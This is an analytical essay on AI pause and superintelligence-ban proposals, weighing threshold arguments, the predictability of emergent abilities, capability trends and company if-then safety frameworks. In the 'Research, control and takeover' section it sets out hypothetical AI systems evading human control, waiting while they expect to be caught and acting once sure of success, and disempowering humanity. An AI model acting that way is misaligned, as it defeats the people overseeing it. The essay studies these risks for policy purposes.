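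For systems below the caps, Aguirre proposes rules that get stricter as risk increases. Developers of AI that combines all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. This could steer companies towards safer designs, but it can't be the main defence against extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

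### How far below superintelligence must the law act?

Supporters of a superintelligence ban who also want to ban precursors or cap compute would forbid something short of superintelligence in order to prevent it. Scher and colleagues do the same in the agreement they offer as a way to carry out the statement. A good part of the dispute is therefore about how far below superintelligence the legal line has to be.

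| Proposal | What it forbids | Today's frontier models | When it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | Unaffected | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Aguirre | Runaway to superintelligence; training or running AI above compute caps | Managed according to risk | When science and institutions can handle it safely, by a decision of humanity as a whole |
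| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait | Illegal, going by the sponsors' description of them | Never for superintelligence; the pause ends once rules are in force |
| Scher and colleagues | New training above a low compute cap, and research that would get round it | Stay in use | Details open; perhaps after years of success in alignment |

Even thezvi's narrow reading of the statement can rule out training runs well short of superintelligence. It forbids actions with a "substantial chance" of bringing it about, so someone has to decide how large a chance is substantial. Suppose a government permits any training run with at most a 5% chance of producing superintelligence. If developers do ten runs at that limit, and each has a 5% chance given that the earlier ones did not produce it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A government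 that finds 40% unacceptable has to set a lower limit for each run, which makes the ban take effect earlier. If it also doubts its own estimates, it may forbid much the same training runs as MIRI would.

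## Can a small gain in capability bring a large jump in danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that danger rises in step with capability. If it did, a slightly better model would be only slightly more dangerous, and a government could safely watch and wait. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point to threshold effects, in which a little more of the same ingredient produces a very different result. Their main examples are a nuclear chain reaction and the human brain.

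### The neutron arithmetic

When a uranium atom splits it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After n generations, a population of N neutrons has become

N × k^n.

With k = 0.99, the neutron population falls to about 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 generations, and the reaction dies out. With k = 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold over the same number of generations. An engineer can get from the first value to the second by adding a little more uranium, which doesn't change how each neutron behaves. That 2% increase in k makes the final population nearly 500 million times larger.

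The gap comes from repetition. After ten generations the two populations would be at about 0.90 and 1.10 of their starting size, too small a difference to call a threshold. So the analogy fits best where a process builds on its own output many times, as AI that improves AI might. It applies much less to an ability that doesn't compound, such as skill at chemistry. In an online exchange about self-improving AI (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a reactor at 0.999 and a reactor at 1.001 also differ only slightly in design.

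### How Fermi saw the threshold coming

The first reactor to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a university stadium. The physicist Enrico Fermi led the team that started it on 2 December 1942, and they knew almost exactly where the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction was.

Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously. Below the threshold, each starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including the first. That is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The neutron level therefore rises more and more steeply before the reaction can sustain itself, and anyone with a detector can measure the rise.

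*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team tracked the pile's approach to the critical point. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. This reading was hard to extrapolate because it rises towards infinity, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by it. The resulting ratio falls to zero at the critical point.

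| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Fermi's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The ratio reaches zero, which marks the critical point, at about layer 56. A straight line through the readings at layers 15 and 29 would have put that point near layer 49, and a line through the readings at layers 51 and 54 puts it near layer 56. The early estimates would have erred on the safe side by placing the critical point too early, and they would have improved as the pile grew.

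The team stopped at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006 with all the neutron absorbers removed. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), physicists had already built thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. On the day of the experiment, a colleague pulled out the last control rod in steps, and Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the instruments.

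A second threshold lay just beyond the first. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a reactor explodes if k goes about 0.65% past the critical point. Below that line, the reaction depends on the small share of neutrons that emerge late, so it grows slowly enough for people to control. Fermi knew about this threshold too, and took the reactor less than a tenth of the way from the critical point to it.

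Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that understanding prevented a disaster, because Fermi "had predicted the rules in advance". They are right about the rules, but the physicists' advance estimate of the threshold was wrong. Smyth reported in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. A team that trusted those estimates and stopped measuring would have crossed the threshold while believing it was still some way off. Fermi knew from theory what to measure and relied on those measurements to decide where to stop.

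A sharp threshold can still be predictable. Yudkowsky remarked to Christiano that a nearly critical nuclear pile did exist, one hour before the critical one. That is true of the last step, but by then the neutron readings from the foils had been rising for weeks.

### What AI researchers lack

To predict when AI will become dangerous, as Fermi predicted when his pile would go critical, researchers would need something they can measure in today's models and a theory for calculating the value at which the danger begins. They have plenty of measurements but no such theory. Even if scores on smaller models perfectly predicted those of larger ones, researchers would not know which score means that people can no longer control the system.

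Yudkowsky and Soares also say that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction. If they are right, AI developers are like people piling up warm bricks without knowing why the bricks are warm. Their argument depends mostly on this premise, because without it the reactor is an encouraging example of approaching a dangerous threshold with care.

How much AI speeds up AI research is a measure of feedback, as the foil reading was, and a critic could argue that it already gives us one useful gauge. METR's November estimate for Anthropic's models is a rough measurement of this speedup. But no theory connects such a figure to a critical value, and it concerns only one of the thresholds that matter.

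A good theory can also fail. The explosion in the Castle Bravo thermonuclear weapon test was three times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert. The designers understood their device far better than anyone understands a frontier model.

In an imagined dialogue about the bricks, Yudkowsky and Soares have one character say that scientists who cannot agree where the threshold lies have no reason to stop. The other replies that the scientists' ignorance should make everyone more worried. This reply is good if there is independent reason to think a threshold exists. The reason for the bricks is that they plainly heat one another, while for AI it is mostly the history of our own species.

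### Human and chimpanzee brains

Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. The wiring differs somewhat, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but humans have no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually. Yet people have been to the moon, and chimpanzees have come nowhere near doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, and that AI may have one too.

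They add that AI models quickly grow by a factor of three or four. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, a thousandfold increase in four years. But this growth also weakens their argument somewhat. It amounts to five or six increases as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved enormously, but none of those increases took AI beyond human control, so if there is a threshold of this kind, most increases in size do not cross it.

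Christiano made the best-known objection in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the heir to the economist Robin Hanson on the gradualist side of this dispute. He argues that chimpanzees' survival depends on skills other than technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at science or at learning from one another may well have been possible but not selected for. Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge on, even though their group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so if generality is useful, they will build it in as early as they can, while their systems are still weak.

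Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for, because relatively few genetic changes separate humans from an animal suited only to a chimpanzee's problems. He concluded that a small change to some designs can produce a very broad gain in ability, and that AI developers could come across such a design. He accepted that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for generality, and found it "very plausibly true" that the first general AI systems would be weak. But he denied that this guarantees years of warning, since developers might then give a weak general system a hundred times the compute.

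In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing". He gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Developers do overlook promising approaches. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type of them in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also pointed out that developers leave a model's inner workings to a training process, which may miss what they want much as evolution did.

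*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a related discussion, uses a thought experiment to isolate the disagreement. Suppose someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they built one. Christiano would expect them to advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while the post leans slightly towards a jump like theirs. Nobody can run the experiment, and neither side has much evidence.

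### Was it the brain or the culture?

The comparison may also be about the wrong thing. Many animals learn from one another, but *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* distinguishes this from cumulative culture, which lets people inherit techniques that nobody could have invented alone. Cumulative culture appeared long after the first known stone tools, which *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates to about 3.3 million years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago.

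Cultural accumulation can produce a threshold without any jump in brainpower. Ngo cites research suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes along a chain of about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the chain is about twenty people long, and at 99% it is about a hundred. The length follows the formula for the subcritical reactor, 1/(1 − k), with accuracy in place of k, so when copying is already accurate, a small improvement greatly increases how much a group can build up.

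Quintin Pope, another critic of the analogy, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that humans leapt ahead because they became able to build on what the previous generation had learned. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in how widely an AI's abilities apply.) For most of our evolution, he argues, each brain started from scratch and almost everything it learned died with it, so a sudden advance was inevitable once that changed. AI models have had access to humanity's written knowledge from the start, so in his view they can't make the same leap by gaining access to it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this, accepting that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI.

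Christiano and Pope therefore have good reasons to doubt that AI will repeat the human leap, and Yudkowsky has a sound argument that something like it is possible. We can't estimate the probability from this comparison, because the human leap is a single case and happened under conditions that differ from AI training in ways both sides acknowledge.

### The missing piece

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI might have nearly everything it needs but be held back by a single weakness, such as poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning after training. Once developers fix that weakness, the AI's other abilities could suddenly work together.

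Suppose that a job takes four abilities, and that the chance of finishing it is the product of a system's reliability at each. If the system is 90% reliable at three of them but only 5% reliable at the fourth, memory, it succeeds about 4% of the time. If its memory also reaches 90%, it succeeds about 66% of the time, a jump that would surprise anyone who had tracked only completed jobs.

But success in this example rises exactly as fast as memory does, so if memory improves gradually over five years, the success rate does too. The success rate jumps only if developers fix the weakness all at once, and Christiano's objection applies here too. Fixing a weakness that holds back everything else is worth a lot of money, so developers will be working on it and selling partial solutions. Ngo would answer that some skills may be very hard to acquire until others are in place, and quick to acquire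 after that.

Steady growth in the economic value of AI is weak evidence that its danger is growing steadily too. Ngo mentions that people can fill in for whatever an AI does badly, which is a reason to expect smooth progress. For example, an AI with poor memory is still useful to someone who keeps notes for it. This help smooths the growth of the AI's usefulness, but it doesn't smooth the growth of what the AI could do against people's wishes, because people won't make up for its weaknesses then.

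### Research, control and takeover

People who argue about the threshold often mean different thresholds. At least three abilities matter here, and a system could have one without the others.

AI's ability to automate AI research matters because it could bring the more dangerous abilities sooner, though the ability does no harm by itself. The reactor analogy fits this ability best. According to Amodei, the world is already approaching the threshold for it.

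An AI that can evade human control would keep operating after its owners tried to stop it. That could still fall well short of catastrophe, since a fairly weak system might do limited damage before people tracked it down. But a system's behaviour may change more abruptly than its ability. Yudkowsky argues that a system has a reason to wait if it expects to be caught, but a slight improvement that makes it sure of success would give it a reason to act.

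An AI capable of takeover could disempower humanity despite determined resistance. Whether a model can do this depends on its abilities, but also on how secure important computer systems are, how many copies of the model are running, and how much control people have already given it. A country that put AI in charge of its power grid and weapons would lower the ability needed for takeover without training anything new, and a cap on training would not prevent that.

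A halt only works on systems that people can still switch off, so it has to take effect before AI can reliably evade control, and not just before a takeover, which nobody could undo. If AI becomes able to automate research first, evade control second and take over third, and these thresholds are far apart, governments could let it automate research, study the results and stop later.

The slower governments are, the earlier they have to start. Suppose they need two years to negotiate and enforce a halt. If automated research would take AI from the first threshold to the second in six months, they have to begin about eighteen months before research is automated. If it would take five years, they could begin up to three years after. Scher and colleagues aim to stop before automation, which is the cautious choice for anyone who doesn't know how long it would take to get from the first threshold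 to the second.

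## How well can new abilities be predicted from scale?

Developers can predict a larger model's loss, the error that training reduces, quite accurately before they train it. But a government would need to predict the model's abilities instead. If it could predict them, it might allow every training run short of the first dangerous one, and the case for stopping far earlier would be much weaker.

### What a scaling law predicts

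A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a fragment of text). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%, compared with about 15% at a loss of 1.9.

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of the training run. The most widely used form, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is

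L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the run. Developers train a series of small models, find the constants that fit them best, and calculate the loss of a much larger one. If α is 0.3, for example, a network with ten times the weights has a second term half as large.

But loss is an average over all kinds of text. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 could come from slightly better guesses everywhere, or from a big improvement on a small share of the text, such as chemistry. The formula predicts the same loss in both cases.

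### The jumps of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case that particular abilities are unpredictable in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They gathered published results for several families of language model and plotted each model's score against its training compute. On many tasks, the scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of compute and then rose steeply.

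GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that PauseAI uses for its capability limit, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better.

Even the largest version of GPT-3 failed a test called Word in Context. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was to blame and suggested trying a different one. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, on about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it beat chance. Experts had suspected a design flaw when the model only needed more scale, which is a good reason not to infer from current models' failures what future models will be unable to do.

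The jumps are less sharp than they look on a chart, however, because the models were far apart in compute. The largest GPT-3 used about thirteen times as much compute as the GPT-3 model that first managed three-digit sums. An ability that grew steadily between two such models would still look like a leap. All the abilities for which Wei and colleagues give a figure, except Word in Context, appeared at or below 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of MIRI's proposed cap.

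### Fifty tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and a task counts as passed only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If the errors are independent, the pass rate is roughly

p^L.

For an answer of 50 tokens this gives:

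| Accuracy per token | Average errors in 50 tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the pass rate on a 50-token answer from about 0.5% to about 61%. The average number of errors per answer falls steadily from 5 to 0.5, but the ability seems to appear from almost nothing when only fully correct answers count. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true pass rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions and looking completely incapable.

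Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The ability seemed to jump when they required every digit to be right, but performance improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the strict rule.

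They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules produced any apparent jumps. Two all-or-nothing rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the abilities labeled emergent in an earlier hand-compiled list. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, the jump disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities the model gave each option. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image networks by setting a strict enough pass mark.

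This is strong evidence about the 2022 charts. The paper doesn't claim more than that, and it says explicitly that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

### Why the practical problem remains

Being able to explain a jump in scores afterwards doesn't mean that anyone could have forecast it. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on correct answers improved while the scores stayed flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. In Quanta Magazine, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised the same objection to the mirage paper, saying that it doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when.

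Danger may also depend on whether a whole task succeeds. If an attack on a power grid needs 50 steps and any mistake exposes the attacker, an attacker who gets 45 steps right still fails. In that case, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and its rise from 0.5% to 61% is a real increase in danger.

In principle, a forecaster could predict a sharp rise in the pass rate by tracking the accuracy of each step, but would need to know how many steps the task takes, whether errors tend to occur together, and whether the model can notice and repair its mistakes. Small errors in forecasting per-step accuracy also become large errors in the predicted pass rate. On a 50-step task, someone who expects an accuracy of 0.98 per step will predict a pass rate of 36%, but if the accuracy turns out to be 0.99, the pass rate will be 61%. On a 500-step task, the rise happens at a higher per-step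 accuracy, with 0.99 giving a pass rate below 1% and 0.999 giving 61%.

Some dangers would arrive much earlier than the jump. If a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, who can run the model a thousand times, a 0.5% pass rate gives about a 99% chance of at least one success. Forecasting danger therefore requires facts about the task, such as the consequences of failure, that can't be learned by measuring the model.

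### Do some abilities really appear suddenly?

Several later studies looked for jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models saved partway through training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They measured accuracy and two continuous scores, including the probability the model gave to the right answer. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the scoring rule causes every jump.

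Forecasters can predict loss from the scale of a training run, so if they know the loss at which an ability appears, they can work out how large a run will reach it. But researchers find that threshold by watching a model cross it, so this method doesn't help forecast dangerous abilities that no model has yet.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a different source of surprise, chance in training. It compares networks that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random elements of training. Even on a continuous score, the results fell into two clusters, roughly the networks that had learned the skill and those that had not. The average over many such runs can rise smoothly with scale even though each network either has the ability or lacks it. A company usually trains a frontier model of a given size only once, so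 its result can differ from that average.

The clearest example of a threshold comes from theory. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. This limit holds however the task is scored, but anyone who has analysed the task can calculate it in advance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. Most of this evidence comes from small networks or artificial tasks, so it shows that real jumps are possible but not how common they are in frontier models.

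A 2023 hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues could reconcile the two camps. As *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarises it, networks learn separate skills one at a time, starting with those that come up most often, and a smooth overall curve hides the individual jumps. If a model has 10,000 such skills, gaining one barely moves the average. Schaeffer and colleagues called the idea very interesting and left it open. If it's right, a model could learn a dangerous skill without a visible jump in its loss curve.

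### Forecasts for single tasks often fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on prediction. Downstream tasks are ones that people care about for their own sake, such as answering questions, as opposed to predicting text. The paper re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a simple curve as loss fell.

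Sudden breakthroughs were only one way the other 28 failed. Larger models did worse on some tasks, scores rose and then fell on others, and some results were too noisy to use or had no trend.

Even a scaling curve that fits one laboratory's results well may not fit another's. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and three of the tasks scaled differently. On one of these, a test of common-sense questions, one group's scores followed a clean curve while the other's went up and down. Changing the text on which researchers measured loss could also reverse which training data looked better.

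These figures probably overstate how unpredictable frontier models are. One of the two groups used models with at most a billion weights, and one of its tasks seemed to have no trend only because the models were too similar. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods may fix some of the failures. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) describes one such method, which gives small models extra training on a task and uses the results to predict when larger models will be able to do it without that training. This is promising, but only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

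Work from 2026 has not overturned this conclusion. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when one team controls the whole experiment, but frequently doesn't in realistic settings. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* proposes replacing the fixed formula with a neural network that learns to forecast scores, and still describes reliable prediction of downstream performance as a challenge.

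### The broad averages have a better record

Forecasters do better with measures that combine many tasks, such as METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

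The horizon has grown roughly exponentially for years, but the rate has changed. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that models might reach a horizon of eight hours by then, but they had not, and several much larger training runs had not produced a very large jump.

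Progress in early 2026, by contrast, was faster than expected. In January the best model on METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered her forecast much too conservative.

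At a doubling time of 135 days, a five-hour horizon should have grown to a little over seven hours in the two and a half months between the two models. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twelve hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a model exactly on trend could have produced the same result. The interval was this wide because the tasks had become too easy to tell strong models apart.

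Two reanalyses show which parts of the METR chart are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a 135-day doubling time, that is an error of more than five months in either direction, which is large for a government that plans to stop scaling at a particular horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A period of fast growth on the chart can therefore result from how horizons are measured rather than from faster progress in the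 models.

METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

The other well-known average is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. A straight line through the scores of two OpenAI models, o1-mini (136.6 in September 2024) and GPT-5 (150 in August 2025), predicts a best score of 162.4 in early June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that month and scored 162.5. The match is partly luck, since the score is uncertain by about three points each way, but the line also comes within two and a half points of every record-setting model in between.

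A forecast made a little earlier, in June 2024, would have been 20 points too low two years later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 that month, and models of its kind were improving by about 6 points a year. At that pace, the score would reach only 142 by June 2026. Progress sped up after reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

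Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this break more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and scoring each curve on how well it predicted later models. On three of the measures, including the index and the METR horizon, the best predictions came from one straight line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles with few attempts allowed. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly.

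So a trend in one of these averages holds until somebody changes the method, and nobody has a trend that predicts those changes. Another departure came in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 beat the index's trend with a score five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. Growth could depart from the trend for longer if AI-run research keeps speeding up.

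An accurate average can still be a poor guide to any one ability. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The gap is wider for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the two at the top of its index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

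### Compute is a rough stand-in for capability

The reasoning models also show that capability follows training compute only loosely. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on Epoch AI's index in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, scored about 140 less than a month later. By the figures MIRI cites, R1 took about a third more compute than V3, yet the gain equals more than a year of progress at the earlier pace. In the summer of 2025, gpt-oss-120B scored 141 and Grok 4 scored 147, although Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute.

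Wei and colleagues saw the same thing in 2022. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance where larger models, trained with more compute, did not. They suspected that better training data and differences in design were responsible. The scale at which an ability first appears is therefore only the scale at which someone first achieved it, and a cap in FLOP doesn't correspond to a fixed set of abilities.

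### What this means for a cap

This evidence favours caution about dangers that depend on one or two particular skills, which might include giving a novice the missing step in making a pathogen. Neither the loss curve nor an index can be used to predict when a model will acquire such a skill, so a government that wants to keep models from reaching that point has to leave a margin or test models as they appear.

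Takeover is different because an AI would probably need many abilities to overpower humanity, including hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and the averages track gains across many abilities. Those averages have jumped, but not by much. When reasoning models arrived, o1-mini scored less than seven points above the record Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set three months earlier, a gain equal to about a year's progress at the time. To go from far short of takeover to capable of it in one step, a model would have to make a much larger leap than any on record.

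That counts against a takeover ability arriving without warning, though it doesn't rule it out. The indices mostly cover mathematics and programming, and nobody knows what score would be enough for a takeover. A takeover is also an all-or-nothing task, so the chance of success could climb as steeply as the pass rate on 50 tokens. But early in that climb, systems could already do most of the steps, and people could notice this if they looked. To show that the ability could arrive without warning, an advocate of an early halt needs a further premise, such as that tests would miss the partial abilities or that AI-run research would leave no time to react to them.

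## Can tests show that a model is close to dangerous?

Even if nobody can forecast a model's abilities from its size, developers can test each model as they build it. The main alternative to halting now, called an if-then commitment or conditional pause, depends on such tests. A company or government commits to stopping training when a test shows a specified ability, and training continues until then. If the tests work, this approach provides most of the safety of a halt and sacrifices much less of the benefit of AI.

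Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the ability to judge risk and the ability to restrain development as separate requirements, since a clear warning is useless to people who cannot stop. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes" so that people can stop if stronger evidence arrives.

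### How a company framework works

AI companies have published if-then policies since September 2023, when Anthropic released its first. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these policies for their AI laws, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

A typical policy has four parts: a dangerous ability, a test for it, a buffer so that the test gives early warning, and safeguards that the company must then have in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold would make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model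 at the Critical threshold would open a new route to such harm, one with no precedent.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset thresholds. If the model reaches a threshold, an internal safety group can order further evaluation, such as trials by outside experts. The group then recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders decide. They may release a model rated High only with adequate safeguards. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, and until OpenAI has specified adequate ones, its rule is to "halt further development".

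The buffer is the hardest part to get right. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed the warning test should still need about six times more scaling to become dangerous. Anthropic has admitted since 2024, in its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It relied instead on rough estimates, which it considered acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

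Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.3 took effect in May. GovAI describes the original promise as a commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but rivals and regulators can't count on it to do so.

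Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", and its April 2026 update added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The company uses early-warning tests and says it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, judged it an improvement but found that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

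Conditions for halting development are fairly common in companies' written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them at eight companies. They vary a lot in how early they would apply, and OpenAI's rule on self-improvement would be one of the last to take effect.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it makes OpenAI's own progress five times as fast as in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI measures progress in generations of models. For example, the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, would take four weeks at that speed.

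A 2026 post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the second condition would take effect far too late. If "several months" means six, research at five times the 2024 rate would produce 30 months of progress at that rate, or six or seven steps as large as the one from o1 to o3. The post puts the total at about three years. Even that is an underestimate, because research would not become five times faster overnight. If it accelerated steadily over the preceding year, that year would contain about three more years of progress at the 2024 rate.

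OpenAI can partly answer this objection, because either condition is enough to trigger the rule, so a superhuman research agent would trigger it immediately. OpenAI also promises extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will become Critical. But the framework contains no test for a superhuman research agent, and an AI that does research better than the best humans is already past the point at which Scher and colleagues want to stop. According to the post, OpenAI has also failed to define a generational improvement, so two people could disagree about whether the same six months of progress met that condition.

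According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no external evaluators. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more careful than the rival.

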